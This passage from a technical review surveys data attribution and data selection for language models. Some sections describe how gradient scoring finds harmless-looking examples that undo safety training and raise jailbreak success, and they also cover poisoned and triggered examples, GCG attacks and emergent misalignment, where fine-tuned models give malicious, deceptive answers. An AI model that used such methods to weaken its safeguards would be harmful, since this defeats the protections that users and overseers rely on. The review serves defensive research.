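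LoRA also reduces the computation needed to calculate influence. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tuned a model with a billion parameters by training only about 1.2 million added weights, so each gradient had about 1.2 million entries instead of a billion.

### How little it takes

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but further fine-tuning can undo this. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that a few harmful examples were enough. It also reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 became less safe after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular sets of ordinary instructions. The paper warned that attackers might search for the harmless datasets that weaken a model's safety the most.

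In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson searched for such examples. They compared each example's gradient with the average gradients for two sets of answers to the same dangerous requests, one compliant and one safe:

score = g_z · g_harmful − g_z · g_safe

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. None of the selected examples contained harmful content, and many were lists or maths questions.

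Such a small number of examples may be enough because the model can already write a dangerous answer, and only its tendency to refuse has to change. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves a model's ability to recognise harmful requests intact, but makes it more compliant in general.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models tuned on secure code did not, and neither did models tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment and have since produced it with other narrow datasets, such as bad medical or career advice.

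The behaviour is hard to trace because the training data contain no examples of it. If a model says that AIs should rule humans because it was fine-tuned on a program that gives every user access to a file, searching the data for similar sentences will not reveal the cause.

One explanation is that models learn to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice or bad code strengthens a villainous one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified directions in the models' internal activations that control the misbehaviour, and traced them to stories about villains and domination. These stories came from an open corpus, because the models' own pretraining data are not public.

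Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients reveal the connection between insecure code and harmful answers. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code with those of harmful answers from the tuned models. If we pick one piece of each kind at random, the insecure one's gradient is more similar to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

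### Replacing the test answer with a direction

An influence function needs a query, and a single harmful answer used as the query contains much besides the harm. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer about revenge that also mentions identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

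Concept Influence replaces the answer's loss with a measure of the unwanted trait. At each layer, a model represents a text x as a list of numbers, its activations a(x). A trait such as "evil" corresponds roughly to a direction v in the space of these activations, which researchers can find by comparing evil answers with ordinary ones. The strength of the trait in x is then v · a(x). If g_v is the gradient of this strength with respect to the parameters, giving a training example z some extra weight ε has the following effect:

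change in trait strength ≈ −ε (g_v · H⁻¹ g_z)

This is the usual influence function with g_v in place of the query's gradient. For the answer about revenge, it identified training data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula in stages. They drop the inverse Hessian, and then the terms that describe how the parameters connect the activations of the two texts. What remains is how far the loss on z pushes z's own activations towards v. Two existing shortcuts approximate this without gradients:

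Projection Difference = v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

Vector Filter = v · activations for the training answer

Suppose the trait has a strength of 5 in a training answer and 4.8 in the answer the model would have given anyway. Vector Filter gives the example a score of 5, while Projection Difference gives it only 0.2, because the model has little left to learn from it.

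Kowal and colleagues call the shortcuts first-order approximations, but the derivation doesn't show that the dropped terms are small. Only the shortcuts save time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions and 1,170 with Concept Influence, compared with 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter, which makes Vector Filter about 20 times faster than ordinary influence functions.

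To test the rankings, the researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half of the examples were flawed, removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. A language model then rated how evil the retrained models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The shortcuts were competitive when the flawed examples resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the flawed examples were maths solutions with mistakes, which don't look evil even if training on them makes a model behave worse.

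The result was different for OASST1, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part and measured its ability to follow instructions with a test called MTBench:

| Fine-tuning data | Evil score | MTBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All | 2.3 | 67 |
| The 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest | 0.8 | 67 |

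Training on more of the data generally made the model more skilled but less safe. Vector Filter gave the best compromise between skill and safety of all the methods, including Concept Influence, and 5% of the data was enough to match the skill of the model trained on everything. Part of the gain in safety may come from training on less data. The model was also never very evil, as even the full dataset raised its evil score by less than two points out of 100.

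### A fault in real preference data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. After preference tuning, OLMo 2 7B refuses most dangerous requests, but it sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The model almost never did this before preference tuning.

The preference data consist of 378,341 pairs of answers that AI2 had collected from 20 language models. Another model graded the answers, and the answer with the highest grade became the preferred one. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request, while the rejected answer refused it.

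Xiao and Aranguri looked for the responsible pairs in four steps:

1. They found 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour. For each one, they ran a harmful and a harmless answer through the model from before preference tuning and subtracted the average activations of the harmless answer from those of the harmful one. The average of these differences is the probe.
2. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one in the same way.
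3. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.
4. They removed the highest-ranked pairs, or swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and repeated the preference tuning.

They compared the probe with LESS, a gradient method designed for selecting instruction data, and with a language model that judged how toxic each answer was. The original model gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time on 120 test prompts. After each change, the rates were as follows:

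| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Language model judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut harmful answers by 63%, and swapping them cut harmful answers by 78%. Removal had no clear effect on maths or instruction following, though the model refused slightly more harmless requests. Swapping lowered accuracy on a maths test from 72.5% to about 68%.

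However, the probe is not clearly better than the judge. With only 3,000 pairs removed, both the judge and the gradients did better than the probe. The confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The three random removals differ by 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the judge's best result (3.48%) and the probe's (2.86%). Swapping random pairs also cut harmful answers by about a third, so not all of the 78% reduction comes from choosing the right pairs.

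Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts. Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 candidates and had two versions of the model answer each one 100 times with the added instruction and 100 times without it, which left 3.2 million answers for another language model to grade. The probe is therefore cheapest for someone who already has examples of the behaviour.

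Unlike a toxicity judge, the probe method can help discover the problem. Xiao and Aranguri had first compared the changes in the model's answers to ordinary user prompts with a random sample of training pairs, and grouped those that pointed in similar directions. One group linked new harmful answers to the faulty pairs. Other groups showed that the model had learned to write headings in bold and to give long replies to "Hi". A person still had to read the groups and decide which were worrying.

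### Why planted examples are easy to find

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed representation gradient tracing (RepT) in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* after their negative verdict on influence functions. RepT describes each example with two lists of numbers. The first is the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which describes how those activations would have to change to make the answer more likely. RepT joins the two lists and ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity of their joined lists to that of the harmful test answer.

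By default, RepT uses the layer whose activations differ most from the previous layer's. It computes gradients only as far back as those activations, so it doesn't have to store gradients for billions of parameters. On a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, RepT took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 hours for LESS.

The researchers mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. They then measured the share of harmful examples among the 250 that each method ranked highest, which would be 5% for a random ranking:

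| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 10.0% | 10.7% | 23.1% |
| LESS | 24.0% | 29.2% | 24.3% |
| RepT | 98.8% | 96.6% | 99.2% |

These results are impressive, but the test is easy. The harmful examples came from a collection of dangerous requests, and the others from a cleaned version of Alpaca. A method could score well just by telling dangerous requests from ordinary ones, even if it had no information about the effect of training. RepT could be doing this, because half of its description of an example comes from the prompt. In a second test, RepT's precision was at least 99.7%, but the two groups again had different prompts, since every poisoned prompt began with the letters "TY".

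The comparison included only gradient-based methods, so it doesn't show whether a safety classifier would have done just as well. Li and colleagues also didn't retrain the model without the examples RepT found. A harder test would include safe refusals of dangerous requests, like those that lowered the scores in the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues.

One test of RepT, however, used false answers that were harder to identify by subject alone. The researchers added 100 false answers to 900 ordinary examples, replacing either the chemical symbol for silver with that for sodium, or Canada with Korea. False answers made up between 88% and 98% of RepT's top 100, depending on the model and the replacement. But the researchers didn't add correct answers about silver or Canada, which RepT might have confused with the false ones.

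### Pruning noisy preferences

Examples can also harm a model by making it less accurate. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of human preference data is noisy, and they tried to remove the worst of it with influence functions.

They trained a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer, on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. For each of 100 validation pairs, they solved (H + λI)x = g_q for x with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that avoids inverting the Hessian. They averaged each training pair's influence over the validation pairs, removed the most harmful training pairs and retrained the model.

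Removing 10% of the training pairs raised accuracy by 1.5%, the largest gain in the experiment, but the gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy between 50% and 70% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gain of this size. Removing 15% left accuracy about the same as training on all the pairs.

Plain gradient similarity was no better than random at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than the influence function at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked most helpful lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the influence function's top 30% left accuracy at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suspect that curvature matters more for harmful examples because these conflict with the rest of the data. This was a single small experiment, and the researchers had removed the original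 posts to save computation. The reward model therefore lacked the information needed to tell whether a summary was accurate, so some labels that looked like noise may have been reasonable judgements.

### When a classifier is not enough

A classifier or a language model judge is usually the simpler choice if the harmful examples look harmful. Attribution becomes more useful if they all look equally bad, or if none of them look bad.

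Paulo and colleagues studied the first situation by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. To build the query, they sampled ten answers to each test question and weighted each answer's gradient by how far above or below average a judge rated it. This weighting cancels out features that good and bad answers share, such as being in English.

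Removing a random 20% of the training data barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% that EK-FAC ranked most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that the safety classifier WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

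Training on only the least influential examples still produced a misaligned model. Training on a selected 5% of the data gave misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%, depending on the selection. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten equal groups by influence score, training on groups with higher influence generally led to more misalignment, including in the middle of the ranking.

Some of this may reflect how well the model learned the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that comparisons between datasets often overlook simple training settings, such as the learning rate. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, training on the least influential 20% also reduced bad advice on the original subject, from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

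WildGuard did better when half of the training data was good advice. It could tell good advice from bad almost perfectly, and removing the examples it flagged did change the misalignment rate. EK-FAC was worse at telling them apart, but Paulo and colleagues report that it was still the better filter, so identifying bad advice is a different task from identifying the advice that does the most damage.

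Reddy and colleagues studied data that mostly look harmless. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular instruction-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers. To save computation, they used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, calculated gradients for its last four blocks of layers and ignored curvature. Scoring took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the top 20%, fine-tuned three larger models and attacked them with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. These are the success rates of the attacks:

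| Model | All data | Judge removes 20% | Gradients remove 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge rated how safe each example's content was, and removing the examples it selected made almost no difference. The gradient filter helped all three models and mostly preserved their other abilities, though many attacks still succeeded.

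One small model was enough to filter data for three model families here, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that scores transferred poorly between models. On two of their three datasets, scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. The tasks may explain the difference. Scores from different models might identify the same broad kinds of data as weakening safety in a varied collection, but rank several thousand pieces of bad career advice differently by how much harm they do.

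Neither study could explain what makes an example harmful. The influential advice tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples by such properties changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. In Tulu 3, the gradient filter removed a relatively large number of word problems and maths solutions whose Python code had crashed. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive. As a direct test, they propose removing only the solutions with crashed code, retraining, and checking whether attacks succeed less often.

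## Choosing training data by estimated influence

Influence rankings can be used to select helpful examples as well as to remove harmful ones. Training a model on the highest-ranked examples is a practical test of the scores. If they identify helpful examples, the model should do better than one trained on the same number of random examples. It should also do better than one trained on examples chosen by a filter that needs little compute, since otherwise there is little reason to calculate gradients.

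### How LESS chooses instructions

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, ran this test on about 270,000 instruction examples. They wanted to improve a model at one kind of task when only a few examples of it are available. Their method has four steps:

1. **Warm-up.** Tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four passes, and save a checkpoint after each pass.
2. **Gradients adjusted for the optimiser.** At each checkpoint, work out the update that Adam would make for each training example. This depends on Adam's running averages, which come from the warm-up.
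3. **Projection.** Compress each update to 8,192 numbers with a random projection.
4. **Ranking.** Compare each update with the average gradient of the target examples, and keep the 5% of training examples with the highest scores.

The score of a training example z is

score(z) = Σ_i η_i cos(ḡ(θ_i), u_z(θ_i))

Here ḡ is the average gradient of the target examples, u_z is the gradient of z after Adam's adjustment, and η_i is the learning rate around checkpoint i. If the target has several parts, such as the subjects of an exam, z is scored on each part and keeps its highest score, so an example that helps only with chemistry can still be selected.

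The score resembles TracIn, which uses checkpoints from the real training run. Here the real run can't start until the data have been chosen, so the checkpoints come from the warm-up run instead. The score uses cosine similarity because a plain dot product would favour short answers. The loss on an answer is averaged over its tokens, and long answers tend to have smaller gradients.

Xia and colleagues tested the selections on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TydiQA (questions about a passage, in nine languages) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks):

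| Model | Benchmark | All data | Random 5% | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | TydiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | TydiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | TydiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
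| Mistral 7B | BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the full dataset in five. Three of those five were with Mistral, where even a random 5% of the data beat the full dataset on BBH. Some of the advantage over the full dataset may therefore come from training on less data.

On Llama 2 7B, BM25 was at most 1.1 points better than random selection, and representation similarity was worse than random on all three benchmarks. Given a question in Bengali, both methods picked Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS picked an English example of answering a question from a passage.

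LESS doesn't save computation if there is only one target task. It needs a gradient for every example at four checkpoints, which takes roughly as much computation as training on the whole dataset four times. But developers can reuse the stored gradients to rank the data for another task in less than a minute. They can also use one model to select data for training another. Data selected using Llama 2 7B worked about as well for the two other models as data selected using those models themselves.

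LESS lost its advantage over random selection when Jiao and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on data from Tulu 3. It scored 60.0 on MMLU, while three random selections scored between 59.4 and 60.9, and on BBH it scored below all three. RDS+, a weighted form of representation similarity, scored 62.4 on MMLU and was also the best method on BBH. Xia and colleagues' similarity baseline used only the representation of each example's last token, which may have made it unusually weak.

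In these comparisons, the methods used the same number of training examples but different amounts of computation. RDS+ used about 6 times as much computation as random selection, and LESS used even more. With the same total computation, random selection could have trained on more examples.

### Selecting pretraining text with small models

Pretraining offers far more text to choose from. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) selected training data from C4, a web corpus that they divided into 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens. They used datamodels, which predict a model's loss by adding up a fixed weight for each training example. The training set with the lowest predicted loss for a given size therefore consists of the examples whose weights lower it the most. Fitting the weights directly would take too many training runs, so they estimated them with TRAK, using four models with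 125 million parameters each.

Their targets were LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) and Jeopardy (trivia). They trained larger models on the selected text and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 38.3% when trained on the selected text and 36.3% when trained on random text. A model trained on random text needed 1.8 billion parameters and twice the training computation to reach 38.3%.

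Most of the gain came from benchmarks similar to the targets. For instance, accuracy on questions about news articles rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%.

The twofold saving in computation doesn't include the computation used to choose the text. Engstrom and colleagues count about 1.2 billion forward and backward passes through the small models. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 2 × 10²⁰, so choosing the text took over four times as much computation as training the model.

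The selection can still reduce total compute if developers reuse it. Each 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text saves about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, so it would take five such models to save as much compute as the selection used. A single model with about 3 billion parameters would also save that much, if the gain is still twofold at that size.

### Why similar text may not help

Engstrom and colleagues also tested two filters that choose text by its resemblance to a target. One was a classifier like the one used to filter GPT-3's training data, and the other, DSIR, matches how often short sequences of words occur in the target. Neither consistently beat random selection. Even when the filters had the same three targets as DsDm, the resulting models did no better than those trained on randomly selected text.

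For SQuAD, the two filters mostly chose formal, encyclopaedic prose. DsDm's choices included a dictionary definition and a sofa advertisement that asks the reader a question. The text it ranked lowest often contained questions and answers, but a model trained on that text did worse than one trained on random text. Engstrom and colleagues compare the lowest-ranked passages to mislabelled examples, which have the right form but teach the wrong thing.

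The filters matched DsDm only on LAMBADA, the one individual target Engstrom and colleagues tested that has no instructions. They suspect that counts of word sequences don't capture how instructions define a task. LAMBADA's lack of instructions may also be why BM25 was slightly better than random selection in the pretraining test by Jiao and colleagues, which used the same target.

### Updating the choice during training

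DsDm chooses the text once, before the larger model starts training. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, instead update the choice as the model learns. (This is not the Yu behind CATT.) They first train the model on random text for 10,000 steps. Then they take a sample of other texts, train the current model on each one for a single step, and measure how much its loss on LAMBADA falls:

score(z) = loss before the step − loss after one step on z

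This measures the effect of one more exposure directly, without a gradient approximation. It takes about 2.5 seconds per text for a model with a billion parameters, which is too slow for a whole corpus, so Yu and colleagues train BERT, a small language model, to predict the score from the text. They use BERT to score the corpus and sample a fifth of it, favouring high-scoring texts. After another 10,000 training steps, they repeat the procedure.

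They compared MATES with other methods on models trained on 25 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over nine benchmarks, and computation includes both selection and training, in units of 10¹⁹ operations:

| Selection | Accuracy, 410M | Computation, 410M | Accuracy, 1B | Computation, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5% | 6.35 | 46.4% | 17.67 |
| Remove texts with similar meanings | 45.2% | 7.81 | 47.1% | 19.13 |
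| DsDm | 44.9% | 10.72 | 46.7% | 22.04 |
| LESS | 44.6% | 246.35 | not tested | not tested |
| MATES | 45.8% | 8.11 | 47.5% | 19.97 |

MATES gained 1.3 points on the smaller model and 1.1 on the larger one. Selection accounted for 21.7% of its computation on the smaller model and 11.5% on the larger one, because the computation BERT needs stays the same as the main model grows. Yu and colleagues report that, at 1 billion parameters, MATES reached the accuracy of random selection with 43.3% of the total computation.

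However, the gains are small. Judging by the standard errors for the individual benchmarks, each average has a standard error of about 0.45 points, and variation between training runs would add to that. Removing texts with similar meanings achieved more than half of the gain without estimating influence. Yu and colleagues used only about a twentieth as much computation for DsDm's scores as was used in the original trial, so their DsDm result isn't a repeat of that trial.

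MATES also gives evidence that a text's value depends on when the model sees it. In a sample of 80,000 texts, a Wikipedia passage about an American football player ranked second at step 20,000 but only about 23,000th at step 30,000. Some of this drop may be noise, but a version of BERT trained on scores from one checkpoint predicted scores at other checkpoints poorly, with correlations always below 0.5. Updating it regularly raised the correlation to about 0.7.

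### When discarded text would have helped

A low score only means that a text didn't help with the chosen target. Yu and colleagues replaced LAMBADA with FLAN, a varied set of instructions, as the target for a short last stage of training. This raised accuracy on easy science questions from 42.2% to 45.1% but lowered it on yes-or-no questions from 59.1% to 56.2%. The average hardly changed. A developer who wants a general model can easily throw away text that would have helped with something they didn't measure.

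Text that developers don't want a model to imitate can still be useful in training. For example, Coalson and colleagues penalize toxic tokens, which works only if those tokens stay in the data.

Filtering also leaves less text, which matters if the model has to be trained on it repeatedly. According to Matlin and colleagues, studies by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), Goyal and colleagues (2024) and Mohri and colleagues (2026) found that when the supply of text is limited, unfiltered web text eventually produces better models than filtered text. The largest models in the experiments had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

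An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, and a filter keeps the best 10 billion. On first reading, a filtered token is worth twice as much as an average one, but each repetition is worth half as much as the one before. With a budget of 10 billion tokens, the filtered text is worth twice as much as random text. After two passes, it is worth only one and a half times as much as the same amount of random text. The unfiltered text overtakes it at about 37 billion tokens, during the fourth pass through the filtered text. The filtered text can never be worth more than 40 billion average tokens, however long training continues, while a single pass through the whole corpus is worth 100 billion.

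The best filter thus depends on how long training will last. MATES partly avoids the problem by drawing a new fifth of the corpus at each stage and training on it only once. Its trials were also short compared with the size of C4, so they don't show how well the method would work if good text ran out.

### Judging attribution at matched cost

Matlin and colleagues argue that researchers should aim to find out what influential documents have in common and turn that property into a rule for choosing text from other corpora, rather than aim to rank documents for one training run. For instance, if one kind of explanation turned out to help a model reason, researchers could use a small classifier to find more explanations of that kind without calculating gradients.

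The proposed test uses two separate collections of text. Researchers would train a model on 10 billion tokens from the first collection, estimate influence and extract a rule for selecting text. They would then use the rule to select 10 billion tokens from the second collection and train a new model with a billion parameters on them. They would compare this model with others trained on text chosen by methods that need less computation, such as quality classifiers or perplexity under a small model.

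Each competitor would get the same total budget:

total cost = cost of discovering the rule + cost of training

A selector that needs little computation to find its data could use the computation it saves to train on more text or try different mixtures. In the DsDm trial with 1.3 billion parameters, random selection would then have had more than five times as much computation as the training run itself, when doubling the computation was enough to match DsDm. The proposed test would also use at least three training runs per method and limit how much other abilities may decline.

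Matlin and colleagues also say their position fails if rules derived from attribution don't beat perplexity-based or classifier selectors on new corpora at equal total computation, including the computation used to discover the rules. They propose that failure on two different target abilities would refute the position at the scale tested. They report no experiments of their own, so the question remains open.

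Existing trials give some support to the reply that selectors needing less compute may be enough. Removing texts with similar meanings achieved much of the gain from MATES, and a classifier for educational value was the best method at the later checkpoint tested by Jiao and colleagues, using only 1.07 times the compute of random selection. Another difficulty is that scores in MATES change during training, so a rule learned at one point may not be useful at another. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* that selection scores can also be manipulated with harmful examples written to rank highly.

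Matlin and colleagues accept that simpler methods or direct trials may settle many decisions. They expect attribution to be worthwhile when a broad category contains text with opposite effects, or when two explanations of a gain lead to different rules for choosing data. In the first case, a trial of the whole category might make it seem unimportant, while influence scores might separate the helpful text from the harmful.

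## Experiments that change the demonstrations in a prompt

Researchers can measure a demonstration's influence without retraining the model. They delete the demonstration, replace it or move it, then run the same model again. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the same prompt produces practically the same output each time, so any difference comes from the edit.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the utility of a demonstration as

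utility = error rate without the demonstration − error rate with it

Suppose a model gets 14% of test questions wrong with seven demonstrations. If adding an eighth lowers the error rate to 11%, that demonstration has a utility of 3 percentage points. If the error rate rises to 16% instead, the utility is −2 points and the demonstration is harmful.

This number applies only to that prompt, though. Twenty demonstrations have about a million subsets, and the full set can be ordered in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. A demonstration's utility may differ with each subset and order.

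### Labels

In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones. The models lost little accuracy, which is surprising because the demonstrations no longer reliably showed which label belonged to which input. A prompt with random labels still shows what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to write the answer.

A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues changed the labels and found that larger models do learn a new pairing of inputs and labels from the prompt. Both results come from models that are now several generations old.

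Qiu and colleagues tested more recent models, including three sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. In one experiment, they replaced the film review in every demonstration with a neutral fact, such as "The sun rises in the east." The labels "positive" and "negative" then revealed nothing about sentiment, yet all six models classified at least 99.5% of real reviews correctly. This resembles the 2022 result, but the test was too easy to show whether a model would follow the labels on a task it couldn't do without them. The models scored at least 99.1% with no demonstrations, and the prompts contained an instruction that named the task.

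*DETAIL* (2024), a paper on measuring the influence of demonstrations, replaced the labels with arbitrary letters to make models depend on the pairing of inputs and labels. With 20 demonstrations, the chat model Vicuna 7B then got between 66% and 72% right on three tasks with two classes, so it had learned something from the pairing, though not very reliably.

### Correct demonstrations that do harm

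Demonstrations can also be harmful when their labels are correct. Qiu and colleagues gave 15 models 32 demonstrations of film reviews. In some of them, they edited the sentence so that its sentiment changed, and updated the label to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). They chose the altered demonstrations at random, repeated each test 100 times, and used ordinary reviews as the queries. These are the accuracies, in percent, for 10 of the models:

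| Model | No demonstrations | None altered | 24 altered | All 32 altered | All 32 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
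| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With all 32 demonstrations altered, 12 of the 15 models did worse than with no demonstrations. Seven of them did worse by at least 5 points. The other five were less than a point below, which is probably no more than one review. (The scores without demonstrations are all multiples of 1/110, so the test set probably had 110 reviews.)

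Larger models usually lost less, but not always. Llama 2 70B lost 12.4 points, while the 13B version lost only 2.7. Qwen3.5 9B lost about as much as the 2B version.

The last column gives the results with neutral facts. For most of the models that lost accuracy, the neutral facts did much less harm than the altered reviews, so confusion about which task to do doesn't fully explain the effect of the altered reviews. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models use the whole prompt to infer how to read the query. If many demonstrations contain a negation that reverses the sentiment, a model may start reversing the sentiment of ordinary reviews too.

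This would explain why accuracy often fell most steeply between 24 and 32 altered demonstrations. When all 32 contain a negation, the rule "give the opposite of the sentiment word" fits the prompt as well as "judge the sentiment". When only 24 do, the eight ordinary reviews contradict the wrong rule. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't test which rule the models had inferred.

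It also means that a demonstration's utility depends on the other demonstrations in the prompt. Suppose a model gives equal weight to each of 32 demonstrations, and let m be the share of the weight on altered ones. Removing one of 8 altered demonstrations lowers m from 8/32 to 7/31, while removing one of 24 lowers it from 24/32 to 23/31. Based on how Llama 2 7B's error rate rose with m, an altered demonstration has a utility of about −0.15 points in the first case and −0.5 in the second. These estimates are rough because Qiu and colleagues altered demonstrations in groups and didn't measure the utility of single ones.

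Whether a demonstration helped also depended on the query. On test reviews edited in the same way, 11 of the 15 models did better with altered demonstrations than with ordinary ones. Adding 32 ordinary, correct demonstrations cut Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on these reviews from 79.1% to 37.3%, while adding 32 altered ones raised it to 99.2%.

The smallest recent models don't fit this explanation, which predicts that demonstrations help when they match the queries. On edited reviews, altering all the demonstrations lowered the accuracy of Gemma 4 2B from 46.1% to 28.8% and that of Qwen3.5 2B from 39.2% to 15.8%.

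### Distracting facts and numbers

The edits to the film reviews changed their meaning, so the labels had to change too. For logic and maths, Qiu and colleagues added distractions that did not change the correct answer.

One experiment added irrelevant facts to eight logic demonstrations and shuffled their premises. This had little effect on easy problems. On hard ones, altering all eight demonstrations lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above its 56.5% without demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, just below its 53.0% without demonstrations. Gemma 4 31B did slightly worse even with unaltered demonstrations, scoring 87.3% with none, 85.9% with eight unaltered ones and 84.6% with eight altered ones.

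The researchers added irrelevant numbers to 16 maths demonstrations, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. On complex problems, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the scores of the 13B and 70B versions didn't fall. On simple problems, the 7B version lost 9.4 points and the 70B version lost 6.4, but the 13B version gained 1.5. The maths experiment used only Llama 2, so it doesn't show how current models would perform.

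### Order

In 2022, Lu and colleagues showed that reordering the same demonstrations can substantially change a model's predictions. *DETAIL* tested the effect of position by giving one of 20 demonstrations a wrong label and moving it through the prompt. The mislabeled demonstration hurt Vicuna 7B's predictions most near the middle of the prompt and much less at either end.

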